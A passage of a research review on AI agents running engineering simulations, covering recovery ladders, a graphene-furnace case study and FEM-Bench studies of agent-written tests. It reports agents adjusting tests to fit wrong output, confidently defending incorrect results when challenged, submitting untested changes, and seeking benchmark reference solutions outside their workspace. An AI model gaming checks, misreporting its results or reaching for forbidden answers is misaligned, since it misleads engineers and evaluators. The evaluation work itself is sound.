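| Model only | 4 | 139 of 150 (92.7%) | 3.59 | 3 of 50 |

The human scores in the table come from one of two raters. The other gave scores 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on average but ranked the strategies in the same order. The two raters' scores were within one point of each other in 96% of cases. Model repair scored significantly higher than the rules (p = 0.003). The difference between the rules and no recovery was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so the rules may have helped more runs finish without reliably improving the results.

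The three tasks that the model usually failed were all static analyses. Lin and colleagues link these failures to thin walls and other features that are hard to mesh, and suggest dividing such parts differently before meshing. In the full ladder, tasks like these would be natural candidates to hand off to a person.

### Unequal retries and a misleading autonomy score

The model had up to three retries and the rules had only one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's advantage came from better repairs. Without recovery, 46 of the 150 runs failed. As a rough estimate, assuming first attempts failed equally often under the other strategies, the rules rescued 12 of 46 failed runs and the model rescued 35.

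Suppose each of the model's retries had the same probability *p* of fixing a failed run. Then

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 35/46,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.38. A single retry would have rescued about 17 runs, and the completion rate would have been about 81%, much closer to the 77.3% achieved by the rules. The model's first retry may have been more successful than this, since it gets the easiest failures. Extra retries might also do little for the rules, which cover only four kinds of failure. A fair test would report the model's results after each retry.

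Lin and colleagues also calculated a total score out of 10, which combines the human score with up to three points for autonomy and up to three for efficient recovery. Model repair scored 9.16, the rules 7.03 and no recovery 5.60. But the human scores account for only 0.42 of the 2.13-point gap between model repair and the rules. The rest comes from the autonomy and efficiency scores, which the system calculated from its logs.

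In the logs, 84% of the model-repair runs received full marks for autonomy, and none of the rules runs did. Lin and colleagues explain that the rules strategy requires a confirmation step before it runs a patched script, and the system counts this step as an intervention. The zero therefore results from the strategy's design and doesn't show that rules can't work alone. But the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't cover runs that succeeded at once or runs of the strategy without recovery, which had no patches to confirm and still never received full marks. The autonomy score is a poor guide to how often each strategy needs a person.

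The confirmation step might be useful because someone who sees that a patch has doubled the element size can reject it before it affects the result.

The experiment also didn't test the ladder as a whole. No run moved from the rules to the model, and none reached the stages that add context or involve a person. The results therefore can't show how often CAX-Agent would hand off a task, or whether the person would receive enough information to finish it.

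### Completion and correctness

A run counted as complete if Mechanical APDL produced at least one image of the results, whether or not the stress in it was correct. The human raters applied a stricter test, but an image can hide a serious mistake. In a linear analysis, every stress scales in proportion to the load. If the colour scale adjusts to the results, the cantilever loaded with 1,000 newtons looks the same as the one loaded with 1,000 pounds-force, except for the numbers beside the colours.

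The human scores also don't fully match the completion counts. The rules strategy's mean score implies a total of 475 points over 150 runs, but its 116 completed runs could have earned at most 464. Some runs counted as failures must therefore have received points.

Different definitions of success make it hard to compare CAX-Agent with similar systems. *A Multi-AI-agent Framework Enabling End-to-end Finite Element Analysis...* (2026) introduces AbaqusAgent, which divides the work in Abaqus among six agents that interpret the request, plan the model, write the input, run it, review it and display the results. The paper reports that AbaqusAgent succeeded on 43 of 50 solid mechanics problems (86%).

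In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared 16 earlier simulation agents, including AbaqusAgent, and noted that developers evaluate such systems by whether the simulations run and how accurate the results are on test cases. These criteria can give very different success rates. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between judging whether a case ran and checking its flow fields numerically. AbaqusAgent's 86% therefore doesn't show that it is less reliable than CAX-Agent, at 92.7%, and the tasks, software and language models also differ. VFEAgent's reported 100% execution success means only that Abaqus finished the job and produced a readable output file.

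*StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, defines success more strictly. A run must meet every requirement for its task, with no partial credit. The benchmark also omits Pass@3, on the grounds that it would reward retrying even though users get only one attempt.

### Silent errors and the recovery ladder

CAX-Agent's ladder can't hand off a silent error, such as the cantilever with the wrong load. The solver finishes and produces an image, so the harness records a success. It has no error log to match against the rules or send to the model. It uses none of its retries, so it never reaches the point where it would call a person. Changing the retry budget wouldn't fix this.

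Some other signal has to start the repair. Han and colleagues recorded the mistakes agents made in 21 sessions with particle simulations. When an agent passed the wrong type of argument, the simulator returned an error. When an agent wrote stresses in pascals into a column meant for kilopascals, it noticed only because the peak stress came out at 900,000 kPa, a thousand times too high. The cantilever's stress is too low by a factor of 4.4, which would be much easier to miss.

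A person can also inspect the model before anything fails. *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divided the modelling of concrete bridge barriers into 22 checkpoints. Agents wrote scripts for Ansys and for LS-PrePost, a program that prepares crash simulations. At each checkpoint, the script had to run and the resulting model had to match the engineering design. If either test failed, the agent received feedback and one retry.

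With these retries, the number of barriers that passed every checkpoint rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. The errors included commands that the software could accept but that were physically wrong, such as a reversed coordinate range for selecting nodes. A mismatch with the design could trigger a repair even when the software reported no error. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the person's feedback from the effect of a second attempt, and the agents used an older model, Llama 3.1.

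MarkovSim, which builds Abaqus models one step at a time, calls the engineer after a fixed number of failed attempts, when it is uncertain, or when it faces an important decision. Lei and colleagues tested it in 18 runs, with another AI agent playing the engineer. That agent checked the work 134 times and made 27 corrections, all of which concerned what the model was meant to represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. Calling the engineer only after repeated failures would not reliably catch mistakes like these.

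The reviews did not catch every error. In one run, the agent reversed the sign of the final stress in a heated membrane, confusing tension with compression. The value passed the agent's own checks, and the reviewer approved it. Lei and colleagues recommend more checks, written in ordinary code, that compare one modelling step with another.

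## A reactor simulation that converged on the wrong physics

Most of the tests described so far came with a reference solution, so researchers could tell afterwards which runs were wrong. Someone modelling a new device has no such reference and may not know the subject well enough to notice a mistake. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) describe how a researcher trained in electrical engineering, with basic programming skills but no coursework in fluid flow or heat transfer, used AI assistants to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. Several simulations ran to the end with wrong equations or numbers, and when the researcher questioned one of these results, the assistant defended it.

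### Six stages and three ways of prompting

Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow at low pressure through a 60 cm furnace tube that contains a piece of copper foil. The gas enters at 300 K and reaches 1,273 K in the heated middle section. Methane breaks down on the hot copper and leaves carbon behind, while hydrogen etches some of it away. The gas also expands about fourfold as it heats, so the simulation has to solve for temperature, flow, methane and the surface reaction together.

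The researcher used MOOSE, an open-source finite element framework. Its input files build the governing equations term by term, and each term corresponds to a piece of code called a kernel. MOOSE can check that a kernel exists and has the parameters it needs, but it can't check whether the user's problem needs that term.

Two assistants wrote the input files: GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researcher ran the files, checked the results and decided when to move on. Chiang and He compared three ways of prompting:

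- In direct prompting, a single prompt requested the complete simulation.
- In staged prompting without literature, the researcher built the model in six stages and supplied only the geometry and operating conditions.
- In staged prompting with literature, the researcher also gave four instructions based on published work, such as the exact form of the methane transport term.

When prompted directly, neither assistant ever produced a simulation that converged, and the error messages contained nothing a newcomer could act on. Some of these failures may reflect missing examples and feedback, so they don't prove that a person has to build every such model in stages. In *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant*, Abulawi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 200 MOOSE problems. On its own, the model solved ten, nine of them in the diffusion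 category. It solved 179 in a harness that let it read example files, check its input and repair the errors. However, most of the 200 problems probably involved less coupling than the furnace.

For the staged work, Chiang and He set a criterion before each stage began. The researcher could move to the next stage only after checking the result against that criterion independently of the assistant.

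| Stage | Physics | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | Almost no change in the methane fraction without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Velocity at the centre of the tube is twice the inlet velocity, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane transport in the expanding gas | Mass error below 1%, and almost no change in the methane fraction without a reaction |
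| 6 | Surface reaction | Graphene covers between 0 and 100% of the copper, methane flows balance within 0.3%, and switching off the reaction reproduces stage 5 |

### An inlet velocity four times too high

At stage 3, working without literature, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s. The correct value follows from the gas supply and the size of the tube. The supply is 100.5 sccm, or standard cubic centimetres per minute, a unit that measures gas by the volume it would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure (273.15 K and 760 Torr). The furnace runs at 800 mTorr, or 0.8 Torr, and the gas enters at 300 K, so its actual volume is much larger:

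100.5 × (760 / 0.8) × (300 / 273.15) ≈ 104,900 cm³ per minute, or 1,748 cm³ per second.

The tube has an inner diameter of 2.54 cm, so its cross-section is π × 2.54² / 4 ≈ 5.07 cm². Dividing the flow by this area gives a velocity of 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

With 1,273 K in place of 300 K, the same calculation gives 14.6 m/s. GPT may have used the furnace temperature for gas that had not yet reached the furnace. If so, the velocity it used was correct for a different part of the reactor, which would make the error hard to spot by eye.

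The stage 3 criterion could not detect the mistake because it compares two velocities in the same simulation. If the inlet velocity is four times too high, the velocity at the centre is too, and their ratio stays the same. Stage 4 also tests a ratio, and stage 5 tests whether mass and methane balance, which they can do at any inlet velocity.

Chiang and He report that the error lasted for 13 prompts before the researcher found it at "Stage 6, Prompt 16". These figures agree only if prompts are numbered from the start of the project, because stage 4 alone took five prompts. If the numbering restarts at each stage, the error lasted for more than 13 prompts.

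### False methane depletion

In a steady flow with no reaction, the methane mass fraction Y (methane's share of the gas's total mass) should be the same everywhere. Heating expands the gas but doesn't turn methane into anything else. Gas with density ρ and velocity **u** carries methane at a rate of ρ**u**Y per unit area, so the correct transport term is ∇·(ρ**u**Y), where ∇· gives the net outflow per unit volume.

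Working without literature, both assistants chose a kernel that computes ∇·(**u**Y) instead. The two forms behave differently when the methane fraction is uniform:

∇·(ρ**u**Y) = Y ∇·(ρ**u**) = 0

∇·(**u**Y) = Y ∇·**u** ≠ 0

The correct term vanishes because, in a steady flow, as much mass enters any small volume as leaves it. The term without density doesn't vanish, because the gas speeds up as it expands and more volume leaves than enters. The solver can balance the equation only by lowering the methane fraction where the gas is expanding, as if something there were consuming methane. In the furnace this happens near the hot copper, where a real reaction would consume it.

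The false depletion varied between versions of the model. In one, the methane fraction fell by about 0.7% in a patch centred on the copper. In another, it fell by 73% across much of the heated zone. Chiang and He attribute the larger fall to a variant with the flow term effectively removed in their main text, but to the faulty term itself in their appendix. A rough estimate supports the appendix's explanation. Without diffusion, the faulty equation keeps **u**Y constant along the tube, so when the gas speeds up by a factor of 1,273/300, or 4.24, the methane fraction falls by 76%.

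The kernel works as designed. The code in MOOSE's *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection.C* multiplies the velocity by whatever variable the user supplies and doesn't include density. This is adequate when density is constant, because ∇·**u** is then zero. When GPT and Claude tried to pass a density to the kernel, MOOSE rejected the parameter with an explicit error. The eventual solution was to use MOOSE's framework for gases of varying density and transport ρY.

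A run with the surface reaction switched off exposes the error. Nothing in that run can consume methane, so the methane fraction should be uniform, and any dip must come from the transport equation. The person running the test doesn't need to know what a real depletion pattern looks like.

The test has to cover the whole tube. The gas cools to 300 K again before it leaves. As it contracts, the faulty term adds methane back, so the inlet and outlet values can agree even with a large dip between them. The test also needs a numerical limit. The stage 5 criterion already required almost no change without a reaction, yet the error reached stage 6 with both assistants. Chiang and He later set the limit at 0.01%, which a 0.7% dip exceeds.

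### A defence that fitted opposite errors

The most persistent trouble came in stage 6, even though the researcher had given Claude the literature instructions. The model tracks θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene covers:

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles on the copper, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. J_dep must contain a factor of (1 − θ), because carbon can settle only on bare copper.

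Claude's first version left out both this factor and the etching. A revision still had a surface reaction that didn't affect the gas, a fixed methane value instead of the local one, and inconsistent units. Another revision inverted the expression for gas density. In that version, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second, which Chiang and He said was about 200 times too fast.

Coverage stayed between 0 and 100% and the methane balanced almost perfectly, so the run met the stage 6 limits on both. When the researcher pointed out the fast growth, Claude explained it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which flow and diffusion supply the gas. After a second prompt, Claude gave the same argument in more detail, and after a third it reframed the argument but reached the same conclusion. It had used the same reasoning for earlier versions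 of the simulation, each of which contained different mistakes.

The argument was partly right. The Damköhler number in this furnace is low, so the reaction uses up very little of the methane passing over the copper, and the methane fraction barely changes. But this doesn't explain why graphene should cover the copper in half a second. A slow reaction would suggest that it takes longer.

GPT used the same argument when the reaction was far too slow. In the model it built without literature, a mistake in the density formula had almost stopped the reaction, and GPT attributed the unchanged methane to a low Damköhler number. The researcher found the mistake by making the copper artificially thick as a test. Because the same explanation was given for a reaction with almost no effect and for one that ran hundreds of times too fast, it is not evidence that either result is correct.

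A hand calculation would have been more useful. The time needed to cover the copper is roughly Γ/J_dep. Chiang and He put it on the order of 100 seconds, which gives their factor of 200. The parameters in their tables give longer times, about 880 seconds with GPT's parameters and about 1,740 seconds with the relaxation rate of the corrected Claude model. The true discrepancy may therefore be well above 200. Their proposed test allows a factor of only ten, so the result fails it with any of these times.

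Without etching, coverage reaches 98.5% after 0.985 of this time in a model that lacks the (1 − θ) factor, and after 4.2 times this time in a model that includes it. Leaving out the factor therefore makes the model reach this coverage only about four times faster, so most of the discrepancy must come from another mistake, such as the density formula.

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, found similar behaviour in a different field. Coding agents analysed simulated flashes of light to find a measurement that would distinguish muons from electrons. In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and three of eight with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right but supported it with a claim that its own data contradicted or didn't cover. An agent may also correct a user's mistake but overlook its own. One correctly rejected a false statement that Eulig had planted in its instructions,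 then defended its choice of measurement by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.73.

Newer models may be better at judging a simulation. In *Solver to System* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash judged with 93% accuracy whether pieces of simulation code were physically valid, before running them. However, correct verdicts sometimes came with a wrong explanation of the defect. Judging supplied code is also a different task from an agent re-examining its own simulation when a user challenges it.

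### False summits, silent drift and eight kinds of failure

Chiang and He call a simulation a "false summit" if it converges and looks plausible but contains incorrect physics. Their two main examples are the false methane depletion and the fast graphene growth. The name comes from climbing, where a false summit looks like the top of the mountain but isn't. Someone who knows the chemistry would question a result that looks plausible to a newcomer.

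"Silent drift" is their term for an unchecked number or geometric assumption that passes from one stage to the next. The inlet velocity is the clearest example. In another, GPT swapped the two axes of the furnace in the early stages, and the researcher had to rebuild the geometry at stage 6. False summits are silent errors too, but that term describes how convincing the result looks, while drift describes how long a mistake persists, so one mistake can involve both.

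The researcher also sorted the failures into eight categories, as they occurred.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | The model leaves out the copper foil |
| Missing physics | The surface reaction has no etching |
| Kernel mismatch | The assistant passes a density to a kernel that doesn't accept one |
| Equation form | The methane transport term omits density |
| Units and parameters | Carbon has a molar mass of 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 |
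| Numerical stability | Time steps grow too quickly and the methane values oscillate |
| Module coupling | The surface reaction uses a fixed methane value instead of the local one |
| Confident misvalidation | The assistant gives a coherent physical argument for a wrong result |

Confident misvalidation accompanies a mistake from one of the other categories and makes it harder to find. Chiang and He regard it as Claude's main risk and drifting parameters as GPT's. Their records only partly support this contrast, since confident misvalidation occurred in both of GPT's staged conditions but only one of Claude's.

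### What the literature instructions changed

With the literature instructions, the assistants needed far fewer prompts in stage 6.

| | GPT, without literature | GPT, with literature | Claude, without literature | Claude, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts in stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Input files that converged on the first run | about 52% | 100% | about 85% | 100% |
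| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |

Every input file written with the literature instructions converged on its first run, but the researcher still had to make several major corrections, so convergence no longer helped to tell good models from bad ones.

The assistants followed a requirement such as "species transport must use ∇·(ρ**u**Y)" more reliably than the same fact given as background. For example, Claude's first stage 6 model left out hydrogen etching, even though the literature summary mentioned it, because the researcher had not phrased it as a requirement.

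Other errors remained. GPT left the copper foil out of its first stage 4 model. Claude omitted density from the diffusion part of the methane equation. Its fast-growing graphene model also came from this condition. Chiang and He write that the instructions prevented all geometry, missing-physics and equation-form failures in the stages they covered, but these examples belong to those three categories. The instructions seem to have reduced such failures but not eliminated them.

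The prompt counts are also weak evidence about other projects, because they come from one person working on one problem. That person worked under every condition, so lessons from one attempt could have shortened the next. One of the instructions rules out the transport error that both assistants made without literature. OpenAI's model changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 partway through the condition without literature. The working times can't be compared between assistants, because GPT's figure counts active keyboard time and Claude's includes waiting for usage limits to reset. The final models use reaction rates that nobody has calibrated against this furnace, so they can't predict how fast graphene would grow.

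The same basic problem appears in larger tests. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 MOOSE problems and let the models repair their input using only the software's error messages. The team then reconstructed the equations from each input file and compared them with the intended ones. For each of the three main models, 39 to 40% of cases ran but had equations that didn't match the intended ones closely enough. When the models received a list of mismatched terms instead, the share fell to between 28 and 31%. A case could count as running if it showed no error within two seconds, so some might have crashed later.

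### Criteria that a newcomer can apply

A harness that hands a doubtful result to a person helps only if that person can judge it. The researcher in this project could not have recognised false methane depletion from a plot, and asking the assistant for an explanation can make such judgements worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 53% of the wrong ones, the latter calculated from the published figures. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 75% of the correct ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted about 47% of the wrong ones.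 Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain.

A newcomer can still calculate a velocity from a flow rate, switch off a reaction or compare two times. The expected value in these checks comes from outside the conversation with the assistant, and nobody has to judge whether a result looks reasonable. Chiang and He therefore advise against letting the assistant explain away a failed check. If graphene covers the copper more than ten times faster than the hand calculation predicts, someone has to go through the equations, units and couplings term by term.

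Choosing the checks takes more knowledge than applying them. All three errors got past criteria that Chiang and He had set in advance, and they worked out sharper ones from the failures. An expert could write such criteria before the work begins, and a newcomer could then apply them without the expert present. Tests that agents write for themselves and physics checks that a harness runs automatically also need an independent expected value.

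A criterion can also be wrong. The stage 3 rule, that gas at the centre moves at twice the inlet velocity, holds for a round tube. Chiang and He's final models represent the furnace as a two-dimensional slice, which is equivalent to flow between two plates. The formulas in *Steady Flow between Parallel Plates* give a maximum velocity of 1.5 times the average, so a correct two-dimensional model would fail the stage 3 check. A newcomer who trusted the criterion might press the assistant to change a correct simulation. A failed check is therefore a reason to bring in someone who can examine both the model and the criterion.

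## Agents that test their own finite element code

In the graphene project, a person worked out what each check should show. An agent that writes its own tests could take over much of that work, and coding agents often test a program before delivering it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how reliable such tests are. They asked agents to write finite element functions, let them run and revise the code, and compared the final versions with reference solutions. Of the 926 functions the agents submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong, although the agents had checked every one of these in some way.

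These agents were writing parts of a solver rather than operating a commercial one, so a mistake could be in the solver's own arithmetic as well as in its input.

### FEM-Bench and its harder tasks

The study extends *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 33 tasks at the level of a first graduate course. Each task gives a detailed description of a Python function that the model has to write. In a separate exercise, the model writes tests for the same function. A function is correct if its output matches that of the reference solution for every input in a fixed set. A test succeeds only if it accepts the reference solution and rejects faulty versions that the researchers wrote by hand.

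One of these faulty versions swaps a beam's two second moments of area, I_y and I_z, which help determine how strongly it resists bending in each direction. The stiffness matrix is still symmetric, so the faulty version passes a symmetry test. It also passes a deflection test on a beam with a square cross-section, such as the 50 mm steel cantilever, because the two values are equal. The benchmark's own test uses 0.04 and 0.06 m⁴, so the faulty beam bends a third too little in one direction and half too much in the other.

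The best models of 2025 had already solved most of the original tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of the 33 at least once in five attempts, and 26 of them in all five. GPT-5 wrote the best tests, with a success rate of 73.8%.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore wrote 17 harder tasks. These include simulations of metals that deform permanently, rubber-like materials, thin plates, interfaces that pull apart and vibrating structures. The 17 tasks cover 11 distinct problems, because some problems appear in two or three versions that supply different amounts of ready-made code.

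### Different leaders for code and tests

In the first experiment, 15 models wrote each function and each set of tests in a single response, without running anything. Every model attempted every task five times. These are the results for six of the stronger models:

| Model | Successful tests | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
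| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct functions, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna was much weaker at writing functions but ranked third of the 15 models at writing tests.

The contrast is sharper on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two versions of the plate-bending problem in all five attempts, but none of its tests for them succeeded. The reverse happened with the Specht triangle, a plate element whose shape functions describe how the plate bends between the element's corners. The 15 models wrote these functions correctly in only four of 75 attempts, yet seven models wrote tests for them that always succeeded. A test can use known properties of the correct functions without deriving them in full.

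Seven tasks (three on plate bending, three on interfaces and one on vibration) account for 94% of GPT-6 Astra's lead over second-placed Claude Fable 5.1 in test writing. The scores also depend on which faulty versions of the code the researchers chose, so a model could score well and still miss mistakes in its own code.

### What running the code added

Hamdi and colleagues then put six models in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. SimpleAgent, which they built for the study, only lets a model run Python or submit the function. It has no internet access, and it accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness for coding agents, with a file editor, a command line and a web browser. Both harnesses allowed two hours and two million tokens per attempt.

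The table gives Pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts), followed by Pass^3 (success in all three).

| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% / 65.9% | 96.5% / 77.1% | 91.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% / 52.4% | 85.3% / 64.1% | 88.2% / 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% / 38.8% | 80.6% / 38.2% | 76.5% / 37.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% / 42.9% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 72.9% / 30.6% |
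| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% / 42.9% | 78.2% / 41.2% | 71.2% / 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% / 14.1% | 80.0% / 53.5% | 67.6% / 27.1% |

SimpleAgent raised every model's Pass@3, the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most. It never solved the vibrating-bar task in a single response, but solved it five times out of five in SimpleAgent. Pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts, improved less evenly, and GPT-5.6 Luna's did not increase.

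The gap between Claude Opus 5's two scores in SimpleAgent comes from four hard tasks, which it solved in one to three of five attempts. It solved the other 13 tasks in all five. Claude Fable 5.1, which Hamdi and colleagues did not run in either harness, had a Pass^3 of 79.4% from single responses, slightly higher than any of the six models achieved by running and revising code.

Some results were worse with a harness than with single responses. Across the 102 combinations of model and task for each harness, the number of successes rose in 41 and fell in 12 with SimpleAgent, and rose in 31 and fell in 18 with OpenHands. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would get a different count in a second batch of five attempts about three times in four.

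Other losses are too large to dismiss this way. Kimi K3 solved one interface task in all five attempts when it answered in a single response, but in OpenHands it used up its tokens in all five and submitted nothing. Across all models, 83 of the 510 OpenHands attempts hit a limit, compared with nine in SimpleAgent. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a vibration task in OpenHands, although it submitted a function every time.

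The OpenHands scores also call for caution because the agents may have had related code to work from. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace. Hamdi and colleagues then ran OpenHands in a container that blocked access to local copies but left the internet available. Agents used the browser in 30 of the 510 attempts, and some used the command line to download material from the public FEM-Bench repository, which held the tasks from the earlier benchmark. SimpleAgent's results don't have this problem.

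### Six weaknesses in the agents' tests

Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 wrong submissions and sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six kinds. One submission can have several.

| Weakness | Submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the axes. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
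| Generic checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver because its stiffness matrix was symmetric and it handled rigid motion correctly. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Tests that share the code's error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results. |
| Tests adjusted to fit | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
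| Untested final changes | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. The new version produced negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible. |
| Tests too loose to fail | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would have passed. |

Thin coverage and generic checks often occurred together, and 220 of the 249 submissions had at least one of them. An easy test case such as the cube can hide a mistake. A finite element program calculates how each element is stretched and skewed relative to a standard cube, and stores the result in a matrix called the Jacobian. If the element is a cube aligned with the axes, every entry off the matrix's diagonal is zero, so a program that swaps the rows and columns still gets the right answer. On a skewed element, the same program gets the wrong answer.

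More test cases don't help when the code and its tests share an error. Kimi K3's mistake was in a task about hardening, in which a metal that has yielded needs a higher stress to yield further. Engineers can give the slope of the stress curve after yielding against either total strain or plastic strain. For a metal with a stiffness of 200 GPa, a slope of 20 GPa against plastic strain is 18.2 GPa against total strain. If an agent confused these slopes in both the code and the expected results, the tests would pass at every load.

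Adjusting a test so that the code passes is more serious because the agent had evidence of the mistake and removed it. Claude did something similar in the graphene project when it explained away growth that was far too fast.

Fourteen of the 15 untested changes occurred with SimpleAgent, and they partly reflect its design. The harness checks that the latest run ended without an error, but not that the agent submits the code it ran. A harness could prevent this by saving the tested version and submitting that one.

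### How the labels were assigned

The six kinds came from a manual review of more than 20 failed attempts and some trial labelling. Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then separately labelled every case. Each received the task, the agent's full record, the submitted and reference functions, and the benchmark's results. All three chose the same set of labels in 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the other 145 and made the final decision on each, with instructions not to follow the majority automatically.

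Hamdi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is how often pairs of judges agreed and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.551 for tests too loose to fail to 0.880 for untested final changes. It was 0.612 for thin coverage and 0.665 for generic checks. For thin coverage, this means that pairs of judges agreed in about 83% of cases, when chance alone would give about 57%. The labels are reasonably consistent, but the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's decisions also raised the share of every label, by between one and five percentage points over the three judges' average.

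The judges also knew that each submission was wrong. If wrong code passes its tests, those tests must have missed something, so a finding of thin coverage partly restates the outcome. The judges didn't label any correct submissions, which may have had equally thin tests, so the percentages don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure. The less common labels, such as an adjusted test or an untested change, are more informative because they describe specific events that a harness could check for.

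### A separate coder and tester

One way to stop tests from repeating an error in the code is to write them without seeing the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied this on short Python problems in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs written by five language models, leaving out those with obvious faults. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

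Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when asked to verify its own work, but they caught fewer faults than those it wrote from the description alone, so longer test suites did not explain the difference. Giving the models the description along with the code barely helped, which suggests that they relied on the code once they could see it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also treats tests that agree with faulty code as a central problem. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, and the models tested were mostly small and worked on general programming problems.

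Hamdi and colleagues tried a similar separation with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One model wrote the function and the other tested it. The tester could read the task description and run a compiled version of the function, but it couldn't see the source code or the coder's conversation. It sent back comments and the names of the failed tests, and reran its tests on each new version. Only the tester could approve a submission.

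With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

In one attempt at the rubber-like material, the first version of Claude Fable 5.1's code matched a known solution for a uniform deformation almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and the code failed seven of its 15 tests. Claude corrected one error, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with it, but one did not. This helped Claude find a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark. The test that exposed the second error was a general physics check, so such checks can be useful as long as the agent doesn't rely on them alone.

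The experiment was exploratory, and it doesn't show how much the separate tester contributed, because the coder could also run its own code and Hamdi and colleagues never tested either model alone in SimpleAgent. The only baseline for the same models is their single responses. With a tester, the number of correct functions out of 85 rose from 70 to 79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 74 to 75 for Claude Fable 5.1.

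Adding a tester helped little on the two hardest tasks. On the plate-bending task with no supplied code, GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times out of five both with and without a tester, and Claude Fable 5.1 never succeeded. On the Specht triangle, each pairing succeeded once in five attempts. Across both pairings, the testers approved 16 wrong functions out of 170.

A second model also isn't fully independent of the first. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs written by 12 models for 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should share one failure on average. Programs from different models shared far more failures than expected by chance, and programs from the same model were even more alike. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability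 only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The study concerns models that write programs, but a model that tests code could misread a task description in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

### Checks based on mathematics

Another approach is to check simulations against mathematical rules that don't depend on a language model's judgement. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a request into a written specification and another writes and runs the solver. The Judge Agent sits between them and applies the same fixed rules whichever language model they use.

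Before the run, the Judge makes five checks:

- The units in the equations are consistent.
- The boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem has a unique, stable solution, and the numerical method converges to it.
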